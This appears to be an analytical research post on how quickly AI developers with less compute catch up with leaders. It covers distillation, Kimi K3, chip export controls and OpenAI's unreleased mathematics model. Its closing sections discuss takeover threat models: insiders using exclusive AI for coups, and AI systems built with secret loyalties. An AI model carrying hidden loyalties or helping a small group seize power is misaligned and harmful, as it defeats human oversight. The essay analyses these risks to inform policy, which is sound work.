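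Fogelson and colleagues reply that bounded measures still converge as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. That is true, but convergence could take a very long time. Suppose that in the $1,000 example the leader's effective compute still grows 14-fold a year, but the leader keeps so much secret that the follower's algorithms improve only 1.2-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. The difference in loss then peaks at 0.46 instead of 0.20. After twenty years it is still 0.17, nearly as large as the 0.20 peak in the original example.

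Followers that rely on open models also depend on other companies' decisions to release them. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open-source AI was the way forward, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba keeps its best models closed and releases most of the others. Baidu became more open, releasing a model after DeepSeek's success with R1.

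In Fogelson and colleagues' model, scale-dependent techniques have the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending, so they delay convergence on measures with an upper limit but don't prevent it.

### Whether copying can cover a tenfold gap

In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably couldn't compete at the frontier. It examined three ways they might make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs.

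A shortage of chips may push a laboratory to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, since it loses less if a run fails. But the leading laboratories can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer, language-model scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore expects the leaders to innovate at least as fast as laboratories with fewer chips.

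Copying methods saves research costs, but the leaders also copy, and they hire researchers from academia. Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that a 10% rise in research spending by other firms with similar technology raises a company's market value by 2–3%. The measure isn't directly comparable, but an effect of that size doesn't suggest a follower can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

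Distillation helps followers much more than leaders, because the leaders already have the better models. Epoch AI still doubts that a several-fold saving is enough for followers to catch up, though it says a big algorithmic breakthrough could change that conclusion. It adds that leaders may pull further ahead by running more AI agents on their own research.

Even if this judgement is right, the lag can be fairly short. If distillation reduces a tenfold gap to about threefold, the formula gives a wait of 6 months plus the length of the training run. A developer can stay that far behind indefinitely, always matching what the leader did in the previous year.

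The strongest argument that copying works better than Epoch AI thinks is how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures this using Epoch AI's compute estimates and Artificial Analysis's scores for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year by the median and nearly 60-fold by a weighted average. These figures include the effects of better post-training and distillation, which the threefold estimate leaves out.

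Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher and used about a tenth of the compute. At that rate, compute requirements fall about 40-fold a year. Magic's 50-fold reduction in compute relative to a DeepSeek model from the same year also suggests rapid progress.

With a 16-fold yearly gain from algorithms and a fourfold gain from chips, a follower covers a tenfold gap in under 7 months. Even with no new chips it needs only 10 months, compared with 25 in the table. (The separate saving from distillation no longer applies, because the 16-fold figure already includes it.)

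Critics of the analysis note that the results for single score levels ranged from about onefold to more than 19,000-fold a year, depending on which models it included. Newer models may also owe part of their scores to tuning for the tests. Reasoning models shift some of their compute from training to use, so comparing training compute alone understates the total they need. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which critics thought had used compute wastefully, lowered the weighted average to 44-fold a year but left the median at 16-fold. Epoch AI researchers tried a similar calculation, got a median of about tenfold and a range from twofold to 400-fold, and called the method quite unreliable.

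One of the critics still agreed that a threefold annual fall in the compute needed is too low an estimate for catching up, and predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Across that range, a follower with a tenfold compute gap and no new chips would wait between 5 months and just over 3 years.

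The evidence for fast catch-up makes a long lag less likely, but it doesn't show that a follower can take the lead. The analysis measures how few resources developers need to match an existing score, which its author distinguishes from progress at the frontier. Part of the saving depends on a leader having already trained a model that others can distil and shown that the result is possible.

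## A test case: Chinese laboratories with a fraction of the compute

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese startup with roughly 300 employees, announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model at 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored close to the best models on sale from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had far more chips. By November both American companies had made their models harder to distil, and the US government had restricted Chinese developers' access to American chips in data centres abroad. K3 shows how far a follower could get before these measures, and the months since then give an early indication of their effect.

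### The gap in chips and the gap in training runs

Analysts add up different kinds of chips in *H100-equivalents*. They divide each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The measure doesn't account for memory or the links between chips.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate, from April 2026, that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That was roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, by Epoch AI's best guess.

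| Who | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| All of China | About 2 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | Probably fewer than 4 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1 million to 2.5 million |

A single American laboratory may therefore have used as much compute as all of China owned, and China's chips are shared among at least half a dozen serious developers and everyone else in the country. The Chinese total is rough, because Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips alone number between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

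The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts China's share of the world's AI compute higher, at about 15%. It estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. These companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies. If American companies don't pay the 60% markup, that spending bought Chinese companies about a sixth as much compute.

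Counts of chips in China leave out the ones that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. Renting even a small share of those would add a lot to China's 2 million.

The gap between individual training runs was wider still. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took 4.2×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its more speculative estimates for two American models from that summer are 6.6×10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4. By these estimates, K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's training compute and less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. Yet it scored 145 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and 147 for Grok 4.

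### How good Kimi K3 was

The scores below are Moonshot's, except for the last row, which codepointer quotes from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (long software projects) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
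| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, rating) | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57.1 | 59.9 | 58.9 |

K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot wrote that K3 trailed both models overall and that users would notice the difference. The models ran in different agent software on some tests, and when Fable 5 refused a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes answered instead.

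Moonshot's choice of tests helped K3. The list has 24 tests of vision and agent work, but none of cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, in Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath.

K3 was also weaker at hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The closed models ran with their safeguards switched off, so customers would have got weaker results from them.

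*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that K3 was about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI puts the average lag for Chinese models since 2023 at seven months.

K3 wasn't especially cheap to use either. An average task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $0.94 with K3, $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, found it "very token hungry", which would explain why users saved so little despite its low price per token.

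### What Moonshot copied, invented and scaled up

Much of K3's design came from published papers. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces several parts to DeepSeek, including the compressed form of attention in a quarter of K3's layers and the division of experts into shared ones, which process every token, and specialised ones. Even Moonshot's new attention method, Kimi Delta Attention, adapts two earlier designs, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. Moonshot spent almost nothing to get these ideas, though it still had to make them work together.

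Moonshot may also have trained its models on Claude's answers. According to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3. Fable 5 went on sale only 37 days before K3's launch, so Moonshot must have finished most of K3's pretraining by then. Fable's answers could have improved the last part of post-training, but they can't account for the base model. Moonshot could have used older Claude models' answers for longer, and Anthropic accuses it of doing so.

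Most of the original work went into making a very large model cheaper to train and run. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation grows quickly with the length of the text. Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it as the model reads. Moonshot used it in three-quarters of K3's layers. Another change, Attention Residuals, lets a layer retrieve the output of much earlier layers, which an ordinary network gradually dilutes. According to Chen and colleagues, this change alone gives the same result as 1.25 times the compute.

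Moonshot had tested Kimi Delta Attention in October 2025 on a 48-billion-parameter model, about a sixtieth of K3's size. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) likewise points to months of preparation for K3, citing a talk that Moonshot's chief executive gave in March.

Moonshot says in the abstract of its technical report that K3's new architecture, training methods and data together give it about 2.5 times K2's "scaling efficiency". If that means compute-equivalent gain and the separate gains multiply, Attention Residuals would account for about a quarter of the total on a logarithmic scale. But the 2.5 is Moonshot's own comparison with its earlier model, so it doesn't show whether Moonshot's methods are better than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

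K3 also took more compute. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the earlier model's size as 32 billion active parameters and its training data as 15.5 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, 3.25 times as many. The table shows K3's implied pretraining compute for two assumed amounts of training text.

| Assumed training text for K3 | Pretraining compute | Increase in effective compute over K2 | Share of the increase due to physical compute |
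|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion tokens, as for K2 | 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP | 8-fold | 56% |
| 31 trillion tokens | 1.9×10²⁵ FLOP | 16-fold | 67% |

On either assumption, more than half of the improvement in pretraining, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from a bigger run, and the rest came from better methods and data. The run was still small next to the largest American ones. To match Grok 4's estimated training compute, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about 800 trillion tokens.

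Moonshot also ran reinforcement learning at a large scale. Its system created 51.2 million *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers in which the model could run code and use tools during training and testing. The system could save a sandbox's state in 133 milliseconds and restore it in 49, which matters when an agent's attempt lasts for hours.

In the coding sessions that Chen and colleagues recorded, an agent typically took 65 turns and wrote 444 tokens in each, or about 29,000 in all. If every sandbox held one attempt of that length, generating all the attempts and training on them would take roughly 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP. That is over a third of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, without counting the text that the agents read. Moonshot used some of the sandboxes only for testing, so the true figure could be lower, but this estimate is far more than the compute used for the reinforcement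 learning that produced R1.

Moonshot then trained nine teacher models, covering general, agent and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model. A developer that relied only on Claude's answers would have skipped this step and the compute it took.

### Two readings of K3

About a week before K3's launch, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". After the launch, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind pointed to this line and argued that export controls and huge American investments in data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. She thinks a small laboratory with good judgement can make a frontier model with far less compute, even if it can't afford to serve one.

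Several people who work for Moonshot's competitors or study its industry were also impressed. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, credited a small, talented team whose research made up for much of the compute deficit.

Patel added that Chinese companies could easily rent chips outside China, which suggests that K3 may instead have done well because Moonshot found more compute. Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Nvidia and Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, also reports that, according to the American government, Moonshot bought such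 systems and rented foreign clouds. If the account is right, Moonshot had some of the same hardware as its American rivals, including the fast links that suit a model of K3's size.

Moonshot argues for scale in its own technical report. It says that open-model developers have made rapid progress in post-training, but most of their base models have stayed at around a trillion parameters. It argues that if they keep refining post-training on bases of that size, their models will become more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. Moonshot built K3 to try to avoid this.

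Moonshot also ran out of compute soon after launching K3, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscriptions. The company had enough chips to train the model but not to serve everyone who wanted it, which fits Somaia's description quite well.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. K3 is strong evidence that a follower can get within half a year of the leader's public models with far less total compute. But K3 was still behind, it was more than twice as large as K2, and the leaders had stronger models not on sale to everyone. SemiAnalysis's claim still holds if "truly reach the frontier" means drawing level, though I suspect many readers took it to mean something weaker.

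### When access tightened

Later in the year, two of the inputs behind K3 became harder to get. Anthropic and OpenAI improved their defences against distillation. On 19 November, a US Commerce Department rule began requiring licences before overseas data centres could supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Until then, such rentals had been legal. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, describes Moonshot looking for chips in Europe less than two weeks before the rule took effect.

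The main account of the effects is The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Two of them said that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but it had not done so by 26 November. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay, and that the new rule could push the launch from the end of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

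Moonshot usually makes a major release about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

Only the missed November date had happened when the article appeared. The rule was then a week old, so it is very unlikely to have caused that delay. The later GLM-5.5 launch and Moonshot's longer interval are predictions, and the second depends on a complete cut-off, which licences, smaller rentals or smuggling might prevent.

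The size of Moonshot's prediction is plausible, though. At the lag formula's illustrative growth rates, the effective compute of a follower that stops adding chips grows threefold a year instead of twelvefold, so each step takes 2.3 times as long. A longer interval between releases would also leave customers with an older model. If each new release started five months behind the frontier, it would be 11 months behind by the time it was replaced on a six-month schedule, and 17 months behind on a twelve-month one.

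Much depends on what Moonshot counts as a major release. K2 came out in July 2025 and K3 a full year later, with improved versions of K2 in between. A developer that can't train a new base model can keep improving its old one, at least for a while.

### GLM-5.4 and the search for more chips

On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it developed from an existing 750-billion-parameter model. According to the company, a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, Z.ai got the performance of a model about three or four times larger without pretraining one, just as its own larger model was running late.

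This is evidence that a follower can partly replace compute with better design, but it comes from the company selling the model. GLM-5.4 came out four days after the rule took effect, so Z.ai must have done nearly all the work under the old rules. A larger model could presumably use the same design. Z.ai was still working on GLM-5.5, which suggests it doesn't see better design as a full substitute for size.

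Moonshot has also kept looking for chips. Chen (2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*) reports that the company planned to make its next model much larger than K3. In November, Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers in China with Nvidia's banned B300 chips (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips each, the servers would hold 256 B300s. Using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 16 months to supply even the smaller of the two estimates of K3's training compute. A deal of that size would help with experiments or serving customers, but Moonshot would need many more chips to train K4.

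### Why the causes are hard to separate

Within a few months, Chinese developers faced stronger safeguards against distillation and new limits on rented chips while they were trying to train much larger models. Any of these three changes could delay a release. Z.ai's planned increase from 750 billion to 3 trillion parameters would have been difficult even with unlimited chips and unrestricted access to Claude.

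In July, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late because it was missing performance targets, especially in coding, according to Bloomberg. Google has more chips than almost anyone and doesn't need to distil a rival's model, so a late flagship model isn't good evidence that a laboratory lacks chips or a model to distil.

It is just as hard to tell how much each factor contributed to K3's success. Moonshot had new methods, a bigger training run and probably better chips than for K2, and it may have had millions of Claude's answers to train on. To measure each factor's contribution, Moonshot would have to train full-size versions of K3 without it, which would cost far too much. Smaller experiments could estimate the value of the methods and the distilled data, but they would reveal little about what the extra scale added.

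The next releases will be more informative. If Moonshot launches a much larger K4 in early 2027, either the rule has hurt the company less than it feared or Moonshot has found other chips. If K4 is late but GLM-5.5 arrives soon, losing overseas chips would seem to matter more than losing Claude's answers, provided Z.ai relied less on rented chips than Moonshot did.

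## Which insider advantages survive disclosure

Moonshot came within months of the models that Anthropic and OpenAI were selling, but both companies also had unreleased models. Until a developer releases a model, only its staff and the people they choose can use it.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a very small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Coups have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse, but AI systems could do much of their work. Political or military leaders could replace staff with systems that obey only them. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts. A few people inside a leading developer could also have exclusive use of superhuman skill at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, and use it to gain power until nobody could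 stop them.

Disclosure would do the most to reduce exclusive use. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing the strongest systems with several independent parties, so that no single group has sole use of them. This works better when the insiders' advantage comes from a technique than when it comes from computing power, because a technique stops being an advantage once everyone knows it, while insiders with a million chips would still have them after disclosure.

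### Four things a leader could disclose

Suppose a leader has a million chips of the kind DeepSeek used. One rival also has a million, another has 100,000, and a small laboratory has 1,000. Renting the laboratory's 1,000 chips would cost about $17.5 million a year.

The least the leader can disclose is that an ability exists. In the earlier example of ten untested ideas, a laboratory that hears of a rival's success expects to spend $27.5 million on finding the method. That is 14 hours of chip time for the equal rival, 6 days for the one with a tenth of the chips and 19 months for the small laboratory. Chips barely limit the two larger rivals, but running each test and working out what went wrong takes time, and DeepSeek needed four months to follow o1. If the ability came from an enormous training run, the news helps even less, because a rival still has to do the run itself.

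A rival that has the published recipe can skip the search for it but must still do the training. The table assumes that the rival already has any base model it needs and uses all its chips for the training.

| What the rival has to run | Cost at $2 an hour | 1,000,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training like R1's | $294,000 | Under a day | Under a day | 6 days |
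| A hundred times as much | $29 million | Under a day | 6 days | 20 months |
| A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's | $1.3 billion | 26 days | 9 months | 72 years |

(The shortest times are arithmetic only. Reinforcement learning goes step by step, so adding chips eventually stops making it faster.)

A post-training recipe for an ordinary base model is a weak advantage once it is public, because both larger rivals could match it within weeks and even the small laboratory could copy the low-compute version. An advantage from an exceptionally large run still holds after publication against every rival except the one with equal compute. The small laboratory would wait rather than start a 72-year run. Its effective compute would reach the leader's starting point after 33 months at the twelvefold yearly growth used in the lag formula, or after more than six years with no new chips.

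Releasing the weights removes both advantages in the time it takes to copy a file, but it doesn't give a rival the chips to run many copies. By the earlier estimates for a model the size of Kimi K3, 1,000 modern chips could run between 1,250 and 15,000 agents at once, depending on how much text each agent reads. If one agent can do the job, all three rivals now match the insiders. If the job takes a million agents at the same time, the rival with as many chips as the insiders can do it immediately, the one with a tenth of the chips might manage it if each agent reads little text, and the small laboratory can't do it.

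With open access, a rival needs no chips of its own and can pay by the task. But the leader sets the quotas, can cut a customer off, and can keep for itself a version without the safeguards that make the public one refuse requests. That last difference would matter to insiders who wanted the model for hacking.

### A model that only OpenAI had

OpenAI's mathematics results of autumn 2026 are the best recent example of an ability held inside one company. Rivals had some warning, because OpenAI (2026) had announced in May that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

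On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. It set the new model to work on all those still open. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time, according to the company's account quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which had only just gone on sale.

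OpenAI claims that 10,000 agents produced this first result, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the compute cost in the millions of dollars, which is plausible, since running 10,000 agents for 88 hours would cost about $4 million at Kimi K3's prices. This is less of a barrier than it sounds, because a laboratory with the weights and 1,000 modern chips could do the same amount of work in somewhere between four days and a month if the model were the size of K3.

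Most of the later results took far less compute. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average compute per result as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of this at between $100 and $1,000.

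The model had tried about 4,000 problems. If failures cost as much as successes, the whole collection took between $0.4 million and $4 million of compute, which a small laboratory could afford. At least one major result, a 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, didn't come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed much more compute.

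So most of the ability was in the model and didn't depend on thousands of copies. It is less clear where the model got that ability. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that outsiders knew nothing about the architecture or the training, and so couldn't tell whether the results came from a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of proof-checking software and generated data. The second would probably be much cheaper for a rival to copy.

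OpenAI began training the model only four days before it noticed a "step change" in performance and launched the Navier–Stokes attempt. In four days, a million H100s at 40% utilisation can do about 1.4×10²⁶ operations, 15% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore probably applied new post-training to a base model it already had, rather than pretraining a new, larger one. If so, the advantage was a post-training recipe, but it was applied to a base model that only the largest developers could match.

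### How soon others caught up

Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, published their own work on related problems at the same time as OpenAI's proof. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and had their breakthrough on 15 August, before OpenAI began training its new, unreleased model. With older models and almost a year of work, they got roughly as far as that model did in 88 hours.

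On 20 November they announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and independent mathematicians checked it with several programs the next day.

Anthropic's proof came 45 days after OpenAI's manuscripts and 12 weeks after OpenAI began training its model. These intervals are only a rough guide to how long an insider advantage lasts. Anthropic matched the difficulty of OpenAI's results but not their breadth, and Alpöge, an expert, worked with the model, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from one prompt. How much compute the proof took isn't public. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also been working on mathematics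 with an unreleased research version of Claude by early September, so the proof may have owed little to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic is also one of the few companies with compute on OpenAI's scale, so the lag for smaller rivals is unknown.

The better evidence for what a bare announcement can do comes from a case in which OpenAI was the one reacting. It already had the model and the chips, and a rumour about someone else's success was enough to make it try. But OpenAI may have had more than the rumour, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI told him that the model hadn't looked up user data, but didn't answer when he asked whether the company had trained it on their sessions. Researchers who rely on a rival's product may disclose more to that rival than they would by announcing a result.

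Customers got an earlier model even sooner. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, reports ten results that an internal version of Astra produced for about $2,000 of tokens in total. GPT-6 Astra went on sale about a month later. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects the October abilities to spread quickly to anyone with a GPT or Claude subscription.

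Safety concerns can prolong insiders' advantage. When a developer withholds a model, even for excellent reasons, a few of its employees can end up with an ability that nobody else has. In late September OpenAI cancelled a new model over safety fears (summarised by Platformer beside Markianos (2026), in *AI is solving math problems faster than humans can understand the solutions*). Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, which also meant that rivals couldn't distil it.

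### Know-how that papers leave out

Even long technical reports omit much of what engineers learn, such as how to recognise a training run that is about to fail, which published tricks interfere with each other, and which small-scale results to distrust. Much of this never gets written down, and people take it with them when they change jobs.

Epoch AI lists gossip and staff moves among the ways ideas reach developers with less compute, citing moves from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI. But people also move to places with more compute, especially from universities to companies. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If people take their know-how with them, the largest developers may well receive more of it than they lose.

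None of this measures how much the know-how is worth. Meta's big hiring spree for its superintelligence group came close to testing that, but in April 2026 Epoch AI still treated the outcome as open. High salaries don't measure it either, because companies pay for talent as well as for what a person learned at their last job.

Rivals needed seven months to come close to the protein model AlphaFold 2 when they knew only its outline, and four months to match AlphaFold 3 from a published method. The comparison is rough because the two cases differ in other ways, and the later team had the earlier models to learn from, but it suggests that missing details delay a capable team by months rather than years.

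Keeping a method secret for a few months changes which advances are hardest to copy only when a rival has about as many chips as the leader. Such a rival could repeat a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in 26 days but might need four months or more to recover an unpublished post-training method, so the method is harder to copy. A rival with a tenth of the chips would face delays of similar length from both. A small laboratory would need 72 years for the run, and no amount of know-how would make up for that.

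A handful of insiders also can't easily keep know-how to themselves, because training a large model takes many people, and any of them can leave with what they know, though not with the chips.

### When the agents do the research

All these lags are based on the leader improving at a steady pace. Insiders with the best model could use it for AI research, get a better model sooner, and then use that one in the same way. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same. In April 2026 it judged the gains so far to be perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

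How much this matters depends on the speed-up. Suppose the insiders' agents make research on algorithms s times as fast, and nobody else has comparable agents for t years. With algorithms that normally improve threefold a year and a follower whose effective compute grows twelvefold, the follower falls behind by a further

(s − 1) × t × ln(3) / ln(12) years

Doubling the speed for six months adds less than three months to the lag, while increasing it tenfold for the same period adds two years.

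The mathematics of 2026 is only suggestive evidence of such a speed-up. Williams points out that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the kind of mathematical optimisation that improves AI models, but that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. One of OpenAI's October papers gives a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic operation in computing, but Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon because the gain is so small. AI research also uses most of its compute for experiments, which mathematics doesn't need. If experiments are the bottleneck, as in the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two models, thousands of extra agents would mostly be waiting for chips to run them on.

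A rival with equal compute can reply in kind. If it gets an equally good model three months after the leader and uses it the same way, it goes through the same acceleration three months later. The lead in time doesn't grow. What grows is the difference in ability that three months represents, here with chips that also add a factor of four each year:

| Speed of research on algorithms | What a three-month lead is worth in effective compute |
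|---|---|
| Normal | 1.9-fold |
| Twice as fast | 2.4-fold |
| Ten times as fast | 22-fold |

The reply is therefore strong for modest speed-ups but rather weak for large ones, when even a brief lead might be enough for insiders to do something irreversible. In either case, disclosure doesn't much help a rival with a tenth of the chips, because that rival can run only a tenth of the agents and a tenth of their experiments. Fast research would also make a published recipe out of date sooner, so a leader would have to keep disclosing to keep its rivals level.

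### What else disclosure spreads

After a disclosure, some of the people who could match the insiders shouldn't have the ability at all. A leader that publishes weights can't take them back, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. An attack that has to succeed only once can cost as little as the $168 in AISI's hardest network test, so a criminal group with a few chips is as well placed to carry it out as a large company. Immediate disclosure would also eliminate the lag that Pilz and colleagues want defenders to have.

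Secrecy also creates the problem that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes, in which insiders keep the ability and nobody outside can check what they do with it.

The cheaper an advance is to copy, the more its publication reduces the insiders' lead, but also the more it helps attackers. Publication most completely removes the advantage of a cheap post-training recipe that works on an open-weight model, because everyone gains the ability, including attackers. Publishing the recipe for a billion-dollar run is much safer because only a few companies could use it, but for the same reason it does little to reduce the insiders' lead over everyone else.

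Announcing that an ability exists is the form of disclosure that spreads it least. It can still do harm, as OpenAI's response to a rumour shows, but it tells governments, boards and other employees what to watch for. Sharing the model with a few independent bodies reveals more without making the model public. Those bodies would need a decent compute budget, because a model that fails on a small budget can succeed on a larger one. They could then find out what one copy or a thousand copies can do. To notice insiders running a million, they would also need to see how the company was using its chips, which they can't learn from the model.
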